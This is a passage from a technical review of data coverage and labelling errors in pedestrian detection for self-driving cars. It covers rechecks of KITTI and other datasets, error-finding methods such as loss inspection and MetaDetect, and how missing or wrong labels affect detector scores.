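Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of cases. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examines whether developers could show better-than-human perception with less data by testing redundant subsystems separately. By one of its calculations, this would still take between 5 billion and 94 trillion video frames, even if the subsystems' errors were only weakly correlated. The paper calls only the lower figure remotely feasible and says that this figure rests on problematic choices.

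### Network features and dictionaries

People choose the attributes and often the scene types, so they can overlook the same things in both. Some researchers instead measure coverage inside the network, which converts each image into a long list of numbers called features or activations. The simplest version, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. A stricter version checks whether the test set produces all four combinations of active and inactive for pairs of neurons.

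Sahu and Carlan tried the stricter version on a network that recognises stop signs, altering images until the missing activation patterns appeared. The network missed 3.3% of the original stop signs and 98.3% of the altered ones. This increase may not reflect how the network would perform in use, because an image altered to produce an unusual activation pattern need not resemble anything a camera will record. *M³-Test* (2026) cites an evaluation in which raising neuron coverage was not correlated with finding defects. It therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it reveals rather than by its coverage alone.

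Another approach is to use distances in feature space to measure how well a selection of images covers a larger pool. For each image in the pool, a program finds the most similar image in the selection, then adds up the similarities. The total is high if every image in the pool has a similar image in the selection. A program can build a good selection by repeatedly adding the image that raises the total most. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) compares such selections with ones made up of the images with the highest individual value scores. The highest-scoring images tended to resemble one another, and training on them produced lower accuracy. Selections chosen for coverage had high coverage and high accuracy, but so did selections that only balanced the classes.

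Feature space contains only the differences the network has learned to represent. Suppose a network recognises wheelchair users by the person pushing the chair. It may place an unaccompanied wheelchair user near cyclists in feature space, and a coverage program will then report that the training set already contains many similar images. Developers can reduce this risk by calculating the features with another network trained on different data, though that network will have its own gaps.

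Barzamini and Rahimi compare a data set with a vocabulary of domain concepts. For pedestrians, the vocabulary only has to list related words, such as "crutches", "pram", "umbrella" and "wheelchair", without defining a pedestrian. Developers can then check whether the data set contains examples of each. If the vocabulary has 200 concepts and the data set contains examples of 150, the other 50 are candidates for new recordings.

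The main advantage of a vocabulary is that it comes from outside the recordings. A dictionary includes the word "crutches" even if a fleet has never filmed anyone using them and so has no scene type for them. But a vocabulary contains only what people have words for and consider worth mentioning. It would probably not have included pedestrians with straight elbows, whom detectors tend to miss. It also doesn't indicate how common each concept is, and somebody has to search the images for each one.

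### Does higher coverage predict fewer failures?

A coverage figure is useful for safety only if networks fail less often when it is high. To study this, researchers often calculate the share of combinations of conditions in one data set that are absent from another. If the test images contain 400 pairs of conditions and the training images lack 20 of these, the share is 0.05. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the use of such measures to predict how well a model trained on one data set will perform on another.

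Cody and colleagues used coverage to select data from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test sets they selected were harder for the networks, and the training sets led to more robust performance. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) also reports an earlier finding that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. But handwritten digits are small, clean images, and a method that works on them may not work on street scenes.

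The clearest experiment is in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), which trained image-generating networks on combinations of simple properties, such as an object's size and position, and then had the networks generate combinations left out of the training set. Networks trained on 25% of the combinations of size and position got the size right in 46.3% of the images with unseen combinations, and those trained on 75% got it right in 99.7%. Adding more images of combinations already in the training set brought no consistent gain.

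This is good evidence that variety can matter more than quantity, though not in every case. When the networks had to combine shape with the number of objects, greater coverage improved neither. At 75% coverage, only 10.0% of the images had the right shape and 46.4% had the right number of objects. The errors often occurred because objects touched and merged.

The 2025 pilot study by Lanus and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained several classical learning algorithms on a public data set and varied how unevenly the combinations occurred. As the data became more uneven, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and adding more data did not always help. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but their results may be compatible, because a combination that occurs once can have too little influence on training, while further copies of one that already occurs hundreds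 of times add little.

Low coverage is therefore a good reason to record the missing combinations and test them, but high coverage is only weak evidence of safety. Coverage is measured against a list that may omit conditions such as fog, and a combination counts as present after a single image.

### Recording what is missing

Once a team knows of a gap, it can send cars out to fill it, for example to the mountains in winter. It doesn't have to record every missing combination separately. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) describes programs that find the combinations a data set lacks and choose additions that fill several at once. If snow, wheelchair users and night are all rare, one drive on a snowy night with a volunteer in a wheelchair covers all three pairs of these conditions. In a test on criminal records, a classifier that performed acceptably on a random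 test set did badly on minority groups, and additional data for these groups improved its results.

Filming one volunteer a thousand times in the same chair and coat fills the cell in the table but adds little variety, and the network may learn to recognise the coat.

Targeted recording also works only for gaps that someone has identified. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if dangerous situations have a heavy-tailed distribution, with many kinds that are each very rare, finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much. Suppose 1,000 unknown kinds of situation each occur once in ten million kilometres. A car then meets one of them every 10,000 kilometres on average. If a team finds the first ten and corrects how the car handles them, the average distance between the remaining ones is only 1% longer.

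Tech Brew (2026) quotes an industry representative, Olson, who compares collecting edge cases to a game of Pokémon and argues that nobody can train for every scenario. He is most concerned about situations that require reasoning about human behaviour. A better detector would only partly help with these, as in the Tempe collision.

### Searching existing recordings

A situation missing from the training data may already be in the archive, because fleets record far more video than anyone can label. Voxel51's *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving* argues that finding rare cases in existing data has become a bigger problem than collecting more. The article is a vendor's blog post, so the claim needs some caution, but its example, that emergency responders appear a few dozen times or fewer in driving data sets, is plausible.

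A developer can start with a picture or description of a wheelchair user and have a program retrieve images with similar features. Suppose an archive holds ten million images, of which 1,000 show wheelchair users. A program that flags 80% of these and 1% of all other images returns 800 images of wheelchair users and about 100,000 others. At two seconds per image, a person can sort them in about 56 hours, whereas looking through the whole archive would take more than 5,000 hours.

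The 200 wheelchair users that the program overlooks are probably the least typical ones, and they may be the most useful for training the detector. If the developers search with the detector itself, they will mainly find people it already recognises. Disagreement between sensors is a better way to find the missing cases. The car can save a scene for a human to examine when the lidar measures a person-sized object but the camera component detects nothing.

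Searching for rare cases also changes how often they appear in the data. A test set of 800 wheelchair users gives a precise miss rate for them, but it does not show how often the car will meet one. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) lists the probability of known hazardous scenarios among the information a safety assessment requires. Developers therefore need a second, unselected sample of recordings to estimate these probabilities, and they can also use it for the Good–Turing estimate.

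### Simulated and generated images

Some scenes are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a moving car. Developers can build such a scene in a simulator, which also supplies an exact label because the program stores the child's position. They can also alter real images, as Sahu and Carlan did with fog, or have a generative network produce new ones from a description.

Artificial images are easier to justify for testing than for training. If a detector fails in simulated fog, the team has a reason to record real fog, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary recording. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to images of stop signs, the miss rate rose from 3.3% to 32.6%. Part of the increase may come from how the program draws snowflakes rather than from the effects of real snow. A detector that succeeds in artificial snow may still fail in real snow, which may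 be harder to see through. Sahu and Carlan used artificial images because they had limited resources, and they leave open whether such images can replace recordings.

In training, a network can learn to handle the artificial effect instead of the real one. If every simulated child has a slightly too sharp outline, the network may rely on that sharpness to detect children. It will then score higher on other simulated children but be no better at finding real ones.

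Generative networks have a further problem, because they learn from examples too. A developer is most likely to request combinations that are rare in real recordings, so the generator may have seen few examples of them or none. The experiments with size and position suggest that a generator can sometimes produce combinations it has never seen, but those with shape and number show that it can also fail most of the time. If a program takes the labels from the request without checking the images, each failure adds a labelling error. With a shape accuracy of 10%, nine out of ten images generated to fill a gap would have the wrong shape label.

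A convincing test of any of these remedies needs real rare cases that the developers have kept out of training. Neither the railway experiment nor the experiments with image generators included such cases. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used real street images to compare postures in 2025, but they tested finished detectors and did not try to close the gap by adding data.

Such a test would compare two detectors that are identical except that one was also trained on simulated images. Suppose the detector trained without them misses 30 of 50 real wheelchair users. If the other misses 15 of the same 50, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If it misses 25, chance could reasonably explain the improvement, and the team needs to test both detectors on more real wheelchair users to find out whether the simulated images helped.

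## How many labels are wrong, and can the errors be found?

A comparison of two detectors on 50 real wheelchair users depends on how accurate the image labels are. If nobody marked ten of the 50, the test covers only 40 people. To count such errors, someone has to relabel the same images more carefully and compare the two sets. The new labels serve as the reference, although they contain errors too.

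### Rechecking 896 pedestrians

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, did this for pedestrians in KITTI, a public collection of street images from 2012. The 1,497 images they used, about a fifth of those with published labels, contained 896 pedestrian labels.

The researchers divided the work into small tasks for paid online annotators. In one method, three annotators drew boxes around every person who was not yet marked. In the other, three annotators first placed a point on each person, then three drew a box around each group of points, and a program merged the boxes. Combining the boxes from both methods and removing duplicates by hand left 3,078 boxes.

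Other annotators then decided what each box contained. Eleven judged whether the object was a real human, and eleven chose an activity, such as walking or standing, riding, or sitting. Boxes with a lot of disagreement went to more annotators. The researchers then calculated a soft label, which is a label given as a probability, by multiplying the share of annotators who saw a real human by the share who saw someone walking, running or standing. If 10 of 11 annotators see a human and 8 of 11 see the person walking, the soft label is 0.91 × 0.73, or 0.66. The box counts as a pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.8.

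To check the new reference, experts searched 200 of the images for people it had missed. They found two, and the reference contained 377, so the miss rate was about 0.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be almost 2%.

The number of errors in the original labels depends heavily on who counts as a pedestrian worth labelling. KITTI's creators had marked some parts of the images as "don't care" areas, where they left objects unlabelled. In this table, "missing" means that the new box touches no original pedestrian box, and "misplaced" means that it overlaps one with an IoU below 0.5:

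| People counted | Missing (soft label at least 0.5) | Misplaced (at least 0.5) | Missing (at least 0.8) | Misplaced (at least 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any height, whole image | 683 | 179 | 272 | 115 |
| Any height, outside "don't care" areas | 341 | 173 | 121 | 112 |
| At least 25 pixels high, outside these areas | 228 | 156 | 97 | 109 |
| At least 40 pixels high, outside these areas | 91 | 114 | 42 | 87 |

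By default, the researchers use the third row with a threshold of 0.5, which gives 228 missing pedestrians and 156 misplaced boxes. They divide the number of errors by the total of errors and original labels, so these 384 errors come to 30%. They report a range from 18% (206 errors, in the same row with a threshold of 0.8) to 49% (862 errors, in the top row). The bottom row has an even stricter count of 129 errors, or 13%.

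The 49% overstates the error rate of KITTI's annotators. It includes people in the "don't care" areas and people less than 25 pixels high, the minimum in KITTI's guidelines, so the annotators left many of them out on purpose. The 42 missing pedestrians in the bottom row are harder to excuse. With a focal length of about 720 pixels, roughly that of KITTI's camera, a person 1.7 metres tall is 40 pixels high at a distance of 31 metres. The car in the earlier braking examples needs slightly more than 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h.

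The count of misplaced boxes is less certain. The researchers accept a box around either the visible part of a half-hidden person or the whole body, so some "misplaced" boxes reflect this difference rather than a mistake. Other boxes in this group belong to unmarked people who stood so close to a marked person that the boxes overlap.

The result covers one class in one old collection, KITTI. Three of the six authors worked for Quality Match, a labelling business that benefits if customers worry about their labels. The researchers said they would publish the corrected labels, which would let others check the count.

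### Four collections and a second reference

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, extended the recheck to seven classes in KITTI and to three other collections. These were Cityscapes, which also shows street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which consist of everyday photographs. The group paid for 5,000 hours of annotation at €4.50 an hour, and at least 11 people voted on the class of each object.

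The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original labels. The first figure in each cell covers all objects. The second covers only objects at least 40 pixels high with a soft label of at least 0.8:

| Collection | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4 / 2.4 | 18.1 / 5.5 | 2.6 / 1.2 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 / 3.6 | 3.8 / 2.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| COCO | 44.1 / 7.3 | 21.0 / 9.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
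| Pascal VOC | 11.6 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main source of error in all four collections. That is true of the first figures, but among the larger and clearer objects, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every collection except Cityscapes. The Cityscapes figures for misplaced boxes and wrong classes are probably too low, because annotators kept the original boxes in its training images and only added new ones. Wrong classes are rare in all four collections, although most textbook examples of labelling errors are of this kind.

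Much of the difference in error rates between collections comes from their labelling rules. COCO's annotators could draw one box around a crowd, but the recheck counts each person in it. KITTI's 57.4% includes the "don't care" areas. A developer therefore can't apply one collection's error rate to another, even if both show streets.

The new reference is more complete than the old labels but still misses many objects. When experts searched 600 KITTI images for every visible object, the original labels lacked 41.5% of the objects and the new ones lacked 11.6%. The new annotators also missed objects that KITTI's annotators had found. Of 849 original KITTI boxes with no counterpart in the new reference, the experts judged 594 valid.

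Even careful recounts by teams that share members disagree. For the same 1,497 images, the earlier recheck found 1,567 pedestrians and the later one found 1,469.

### Boxes that fit the wrong moment

Asking more annotators helps with slips and doubtful cases, but not with an error they would all make. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error in the three-dimensional boxes that annotators fit around lidar points.

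A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds for one turn. A car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time, but its labelled box has to show where it was at one reference moment. If the laser hit the car 30 milliseconds after that moment, a box that fits the points perfectly is 0.9 metres too far forward. An annotator who checks the box against the points will not find the error.

To correct the boxes, the researchers estimated each vehicle's position, direction, speed, acceleration and rate of turn over a whole recording. A program searched for values that gave a physically plausible path. It also used the estimated motion to shift every lidar point to the reference moment, and favoured boxes that tightly enclosed the shifted points. The researchers estimated the labelling error as the difference between the original and corrected positions.

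They applied the method to ten recordings from each of three collections: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private one. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, while distance from the recording vehicle made no clear difference. The corrected boxes enclosed 18% to 30% more of the shifted points.

That last figure is weak evidence, because the program had searched for boxes that enclose many points. The direction of the errors is more convincing. The boxes tended to be too far forward in Argoverse 2, where the lidar points were recorded after the reference moment, and too far back in the other two collections, where the lidar scanned most of the traffic before it.

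The figures are not averages for whole collections, because the researchers chose the ten Argoverse 2 recordings with the fastest objects and, in all three collections, left out anything slower than 3 metres per second. This speed limit excludes most pedestrians, but they are hardly affected because someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 15 centimetres during one turn of the lidar.

### Turning disagreements into a list of suspects

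The recheck of KITTI pedestrians took annotators almost 200 hours, or nearly eight minutes per image, based on the average times that Penquitt and colleagues report. At that rate, a million images would take about 130,000 hours, so developers want a program to choose which labels people look at.

Most such programs start from disagreements between the labels and a trained detector, either of which may be wrong. In the four-collection study, Penquitt and colleagues kept even detections with very low confidence, and fewer than 2% of those that matched no KITTI label pointed to a labelling error. Someone who checked these detections in random order would look at 56 boxes, on average, for each error, so the methods differ mainly in how they sort the detections.

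Confident learning, which Northcutt and others developed for image classification, looks for labels that give the wrong class. A network first scores objects it was not trained on for each class. Suppose objects labelled "rider" get an average rider score of 0.7. If an object labelled "pedestrian" gets a rider score of 0.8, the program counts it as a probable rider. From these counts it estimates how often annotators confuse each pair of classes and flags the labels most likely to be wrong.

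According to *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023), confident learning assumes that errors do not depend on the image. This is doubtful for street scenes, where annotators are more likely to confuse classes in the dark or at a distance. Confident learning also starts from an existing label, so in this form it cannot find a pedestrian the annotators missed.

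Schubert and colleagues instead sort by the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Their method needs a detector with two stages, one that proposes regions where there may be an object and one that refines the box and chooses a class. The program adds every existing label to the proposals, calculates the loss for each proposal at both stages, and puts the highest totals at the top of the list. Each kind of error raises a different part of the total:

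- If a pedestrian has no label, the detector is confident that there is an object where the labels show background.
- If the class is wrong, the loss for the class is high in the second stage.
- If the box is misplaced, the loss for its position is high.
- If there is no object in the box, both stages give the label a low score.

They tested the method on a collection of US driving images after altering 20% of the labels, divided equally among the four kinds of error. At the best cut-off, loss inspection reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 57%. When they trained the detector on the altered labels as well, the score fell to 36%. Real projects are closer to the second case, since developers usually have no clean labels to train the detector on.

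To find real errors, they checked the 200 most suspicious proposals in each collection by hand. In KITTI they found 96 labelling errors, 75 of which were labels with no visible object. Many of these recurred over several frames, for example when a bus hid someone whose box stayed in place. None of the 96 was a missing label, although the later rechecks found many missing labels in KITTI.

ObjectLab, from the company Cleanlab, also compares predictions with labels, but it was designed to rate whole images. An image gets a low score if the detector confidently finds unlabelled objects, or if boxes fit poorly or classes appear swapped. The original version counts an object as overlooked only if the detector's confidence is above 0.95.

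MetaDetect trains a second model to predict which of the detector's boxes are correct, then flags boxes that match no label but that the second model scores as probably correct. But the second model learns what is "correct" from the same labels, so boxes around people whom the annotators consistently left unmarked can rank near the bottom of the list of suspected errors.

In 2022, Kang and others published learned observation assertions, a method for finding label errors, and tried it on driving data from Lyft. A program learns from existing labels how large objects of each class usually are and how fast they move, then flags unlikely combinations, such as a "pedestrian" the size of a van. It would also flag an object that the detector follows steadily through many frames but that has no label.

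### Trials on real errors

In the recheck of KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues tested loss inspection, ObjectLab and MetaDetect against their new reference. They counted people at least 25 pixels high with a soft label above 0.8, including those in "don't care" areas. This gave the methods 330 errors to find.

Any sorting method could find only the errors for which one of the two detectors had proposed a box. YOLOX proposed boxes for 186 of the 330 errors, so 44% would have stayed undetected even if people had checked its whole list. Cascade RCNN proposed boxes for 260 and missed 21%. When the researchers also counted smaller people and less certain cases, up to 66% of the errors stayed undetected. They explain that the detectors rarely predict small boxes because their training data contained few small objects.

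Sorting helped less than one might expect. MetaDetect's ranking was better than ranking by confidence alone for YOLOX, but worse for Cascade RCNN. ObjectLab did much worse than the other methods, probably because the researchers had removed its confidence limit of 0.95 to get a score for every box. Still, with most of the methods, people found between 150 and 200 errors in no more working time than the fastest way of labelling the images from scratch.

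Once a suspicious box is found, someone still has to decide whether it contains a pedestrian. In the quickest procedure, 11 people answered the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?", which took 38 seconds of working time per box. This introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers conclude that low-quality rechecking adds more errors than it removes.

Suppose 70% of all possible annotators would call an object a pedestrian, and the team accepts only objects with at least 80% of the votes. With 11 votes, the object would still be accepted by chance 31% of the time. With 44 votes, this falls to 6%. If a list contains many doubtful objects and few real errors, the wrong acceptances can outnumber the repairs.

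The trial may exaggerate the advantage of the more expensive procedures. Those procedures used the same questions about humans and activities that the researchers used to build the reference, so their labels would tend to agree with it even where both were wrong.

The larger study tested the methods again on all seven KITTI classes. This time Penquitt and colleagues used Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects by their written names, for every method except loss inspection, which needs a different type of detector. In the table, precision is the share of flagged boxes that point to a labelling error, and recall is the share of labelling errors found:

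| Sorted by | Precision, all errors | Recall, all errors | Precision, larger and clearer errors | Recall, larger and clearer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 57% | 62% | 20% | 49% |
| Loss inspection | 21% | 25% | 5% | 14% |
| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% | 23% | 28% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% | 36% | 48% |

Sorting by the detector's confidence worked best for all errors together. One likely reason is that KITTI's "don't care" areas are full of unlabelled cars and people, so nearly any confident detection there counts as a found error. MetaDetect did better on the larger and clearer errors. At its best cut-off, people would look at about 134 boxes to find 48 of every 100 such errors.

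Loss inspection performed best on simulated errors but worst here. The different detector may partly explain this. The simulation was also easier in one respect, because Schubert and colleagues deleted labels at random, including those of large pedestrians in plain view. Real annotators mostly overlook people who are small or partly hidden, and the detector's predictions for such people are also uncertain.

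### Correct labels that look wrong

A high loss shows only that the detector and the label disagree. Suppose someone has labelled a dustbin "pedestrian" by mistake, and the detector gives it a pedestrian score of 0.05. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, or about 3.0. If the detector was trained on very few wheelchair users, it may also give 0.05 to one who is correctly labelled. The loss is the same, so a program that uses only the loss can't distinguish the wrong label from the correct one.

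Schubert and colleagues searched two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC, and checked the 200 most suspicious proposals in each dataset. They found no labelling error in 151 of the COCO proposals and 177 of the Pascal VOC proposals. The researchers explain that objects in these collections vary greatly in appearance. The detector mistook some correctly labelled objects for background, and the resulting loss was high enough to put them at the top of the list. Searching only for missing labels raised the share of real errors from 24.5% to 61% in COCO and from 11.5% to 71.5% in Pascal VOC.

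They also prove that the loss separates correct from wrong labels, under conditions that rare cases can violate. Suppose a random share p of the labels has the wrong class, spread evenly over the other C − 1 classes. If the network has learned these frequencies to within a margin κ, then

loss of a correct label < −ln(1 − p − κ)

loss of a wrong label > −ln(κ + p/(C − 1))

With seven classes, 10% wrong labels and a margin κ of 0.1, the limits are far apart, at 0.22 and 2.15. But the guarantee can fail for up to a fraction 2ε/κ² of the inputs, where ε is an upper limit on the network's average error. If ε is 0.0001, that fraction is 2%. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the pedestrians, the guarantee could fail for all of them.

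Automatic deletion can therefore remove the examples a detector most needs. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pedestrian labels, of which 100 are wrong and 50 correctly mark wheelchair users. If the 200 labels with the highest loss consist of 90 wrong ones, 30 wheelchair users and 80 other people who are hard to recognise, deleting them removes 90% of the errors, but also 60% of the wheelchair users and only 0.8% of the other correct labels. The overall error rate falls, so a team that looks only at that rate will consider the cleaning a success.

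Some methods exclude labels without human review. Schubert and colleagues describe a method for aerial images, by Hu and others, that drops labels with a suspicious class during training. If people check the flagged labels first, they can keep the wheelchair users and treat the high loss as a reason to record more of them.

However, annotators have to be asked the right question. In the KITTI recheck, all 11 annotators recognise a wheelchair user as human, but only one describes the person as walking or standing, so the soft label is 0.09. That low score suits KITTI, which has a separate class for sitting people. If a team uses the same questions to check labels for an automatic brake and has no such class, its reviewers will remove correct labels.

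Missing labels are also harder to find for rare groups. A detector that overlooks 60% of wheelchair users will propose no box for about six in ten of those the annotators missed, so they never reach the list. People can find these missing labels by searching whole images, as they did to build the KITTI reference. At just under eight minutes per image, searching 500 randomly chosen images takes about 65 hours. This search corrects few of the labels in a large data set, but it lets the team estimate how many errors remain, including those its detector would not flag.

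## What do labelling errors do to a detector and to its test score?

The number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm they do. If annotators skip 30% of pedestrians at random, developers can repair most of the damage by changing one setting. That setting does not help if annotators always skip people on scooters, even if they skip far fewer people overall. Errors in the test set change the score that developers use to judge the detector, but not the detector itself.

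### How a missing label lowers the score

Take all the spots in the training images that look alike to the network, such as dark upright shapes of a certain size. A share p of them are really pedestrians, and a share q have a pedestrian label. The network can't tell these spots apart, so it gives them all the same score s. With the logarithmic loss used earlier, their average loss is

−q · ln s − (1 − q) · ln(1 − s)

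The second term comes from the spots without a label, which training treats as background. The loss is smallest when s = q, so the ideal score equals the share of spots with a label. If annotators label every pedestrian, the ideal score is p. If they miss a share r of the pedestrians, it is

s = (1 − r) · p

With p = 0.65 and r = 0.3, the score falls from 0.65 to 0.455. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector discards these spots, although 65% of them are pedestrians. Even a spot that is certainly a pedestrian scores only 0.7. If annotators miss more than half of all pedestrians, no score reaches 0.5, so the detector detects no pedestrians.

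If r is the same for all pedestrians, every score shrinks by the same factor, and developers can correct for this simply by multiplying the threshold by that factor. A threshold of 0.35 then gives the same decisions as 0.5 did before the scores shrank. More images with the same error rate would not help, because they only bring the scores closer to (1 − r)p.

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, deleted the labels of 10% of the objects in Pascal VOC and trained Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, with the remaining labels. The detector found fewer of an image's unlabelled objects just after training on that image than just before. It had recovered by the next pass through the data, apparently because it had learned from similar labelled objects in other images. Over the first five passes it found more and more of the unlabelled objects, but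 always a smaller share than of the labelled ones.

The formula assumes that the network cannot distinguish labelled pedestrians from unlabelled ones. A large network can memorise individual images after long training, so real scores will differ from those the formula gives.

### Near and distant pedestrians

In practice r varies, because annotators miss small and half-hidden people more often than others. Suppose they leave out 5% of near pedestrians and 60% of distant ones:

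| | Ideal score with all labels | Ideal score with missing labels | Threshold equivalent to the old 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.475 |
| Distant | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.475, the detector reports no distant pedestrians, because the clearest of them scores only 0.4. At 0.2, it treats distant pedestrians as it did before, but it also reports near objects that have only a 21% chance of being a pedestrian, so the car brakes for dustbins. No single threshold restores the detector's earlier behaviour for both near and distant objects.

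Labelling errors are called random here if they are equally likely for every object, and systematic if they depend on what the object is or where it stands. Randomly missing labels shrink all of the detector's confidence scores evenly and keep their order, while systematically missing labels make it score some real pedestrians lower than objects that only resemble pedestrians.

Developers who know both error rates could set different thresholds for small and large boxes, because box size roughly indicates distance. They can't set a separate threshold for people on scooters, because the detector would first have to recognise them, and the missing labels have trained it to treat them as background.

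Some training methods try to correct for missing labels directly. Yang and her co-authors replaced the usual loss for the first stage of their detector with

π · R⁺ + max(0, Rᵤ − π · R⁻)

Here π is the estimated share of regions that contain an object. R⁺ is the average loss on labelled objects when "object" is treated as the correct answer, and R⁻ is their average loss when "background" is. Rᵤ is the average loss on unlabelled regions when training treats them all as background. Subtracting π · R⁻ from Rᵤ removes the part of the loss that probably comes from real objects. On a subset of OpenImages, a large collection whose original labels are incomplete, this correction raised the detector's average precision (explained below) from 33.6 to 36.6.

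The correction uses labelled objects to represent unlabelled ones, so it suits labels that are missing at random. If most of the missing labels belong to distant pedestrians, the labelled objects represent the unlabelled ones poorly.

### Wrong classes and misplaced boxes

Suppose annotators swap "pedestrian" and "rider" at random for a share w of people. Someone who is a pedestrian with probability p then gets an ideal pedestrian score of

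(1 − w) · p + w · (1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and w = 0.1, the score is 0.82 instead of 0.9. "Pedestrian" remains the more likely class as long as w is below 0.5. But suppose the guidelines count people on scooters as pedestrians, and annotators wrongly label 60% of them as riders. If the network can recognise a scooter, its ideal output for everyone on one is "rider" with a score of 0.6, so it misclassifies all of them even though only 60% of the labels were wrong.

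The way annotators are questioned can cause systematic errors of this type. When Penquitt and colleagues rechecked four datasets, they showed annotators a proposed class for each object, then asked again about a small sample without the proposal. For kitchen objects in COCO, showing the proposal raised that class's share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points, which a statistical correction reduced to 7.2 points. The proposals had no such effect in KITTI.

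Random errors in the position of a box tend to cancel out. With a squared loss, the best prediction for an edge is the average of its labelled positions, which is correct if the errors to the left and right balance. But if every labelled box is 10 pixels too far right, the network learns the same shift. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) deals with such a case, in which two sensors on a drone are misaligned and boxes that fit one sensor's image are shifted in the other's. Methods for training on noisy labels usually assume that many of the labels are good, but in this case none are.

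Conflicting labelling rules can also produce a box that follows neither rule. In the earlier example, one annotator marked only the visible 40 pixels of a half-hidden pedestrian's height and another estimated the full 100. If annotators are evenly split between the two rules, the ideal box is 70 pixels high. Its IoU is 0.57 with the short box and 0.70 with the tall one, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5 whichever rule the test labels follow.

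The lower edge is still 30 pixels above the person's feet. If the camera is at head height and the car calculates distance from the lower edge of the box, a person 12 metres away seems to be more than 17 metres away. A brake designed to act at 10 metres would act at 7.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

To measure the effect on real detectors, researchers alter a known share of the training labels and usually report the result as mean average precision (mAP). The average precision for a class is the area under the curve of precision against recall, calculated at every confidence threshold for the detector's boxes. The mAP is the average over all classes, and a perfect score is 100.

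Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques* (2023), introduced five kinds of error into traffic photographs from COCO, simulated street scenes and chest X-rays. They altered 10% or 30% of the labels and trained each detector 20 times. Schubert and colleagues, whose simulated errors appeared above as a test for error-finding programs, also measured what those errors did to the detectors. These are some of the results for traffic images:

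| Altered training labels | Detector | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong class (Chan and colleagues) | YOLOv3 with DarkNet | 43 | 39 |
| 10% moved and shrunken boxes (Chan and colleagues) | YOLOv3 with MobileNet | 44 | 43 |
| 20%, four kinds of error mixed (Schubert and colleagues) | Two-stage detector with Swin-T | 52.1 | 50.3 |
| 20%, four kinds of error mixed (Schubert and colleagues) | Two-stage detector with ResNeSt101 | 56.8 | 52.9 |

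These losses are small compared with the share of wrong labels. Schubert and colleagues note that the larger network, ResNeSt101, lost more, possibly because it has more capacity to memorise wrong labels. The two networks also differ in design, so size may not be the reason. ResNeSt101 still had the higher score after training on the altered labels.

Chan and colleagues argue that mAP misses part of the harm because it penalises mistaking a person for a train no more than mistaking a bus for a train. They developed a second measure that weights a false detection by 2 if it confuses broad groups, such as people and vehicles, and by 0.5 if it confuses classes within a group. In the first row of the table, this measure fell by 31%, from 0.49 to 0.34, while mAP fell by 9%. For the moved boxes, it fell from 0.59 to 0.51, although the change in mAP was within the margin of error. The size of these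 drops depends partly on the weights, which the researchers chose after trying many combinations.

Surprisingly, badly placed boxes make a detector confuse classes. The paper suggests that objects of the same kind usually have boxes of similar size, so a detector trained on boxes of the wrong size may mistake a traffic light for a vehicle. Extra boxes in random places did the least damage.

The most robust remedy in the trials was an ensemble of three detectors that vote on each box. On average, it did 34% better than the single detectors on the weighted measure. However, the car has to run three networks instead of one, and voting won't help if all three were trained on the same labels and learned to treat people on scooters as background.

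Another way to measure the harm is to correct real errors and train again. Researchers did this with three corrected versions of the labels for KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 frames for detecting cars and vans. One version followed strict rules on minimum size, fit and visibility. In another, an annotator marked every vehicle they could identify. In the third, the annotator only deleted boxes that did not belong to a visible vehicle, which removed 612 boxes (8.2% of the total).

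They trained a one-stage detector (YOLOv5), a two-stage detector (Faster R-CNN) and a transformer (DETR) on the original labels and on each version. When tested on either of the two fully redrawn versions, all three detectors did better if they had been trained on redrawn labels. Training on the version with every identifiable vehicle gave the best results. Deleting the wrong boxes helped YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, but DETR lost three to four points of mAP.

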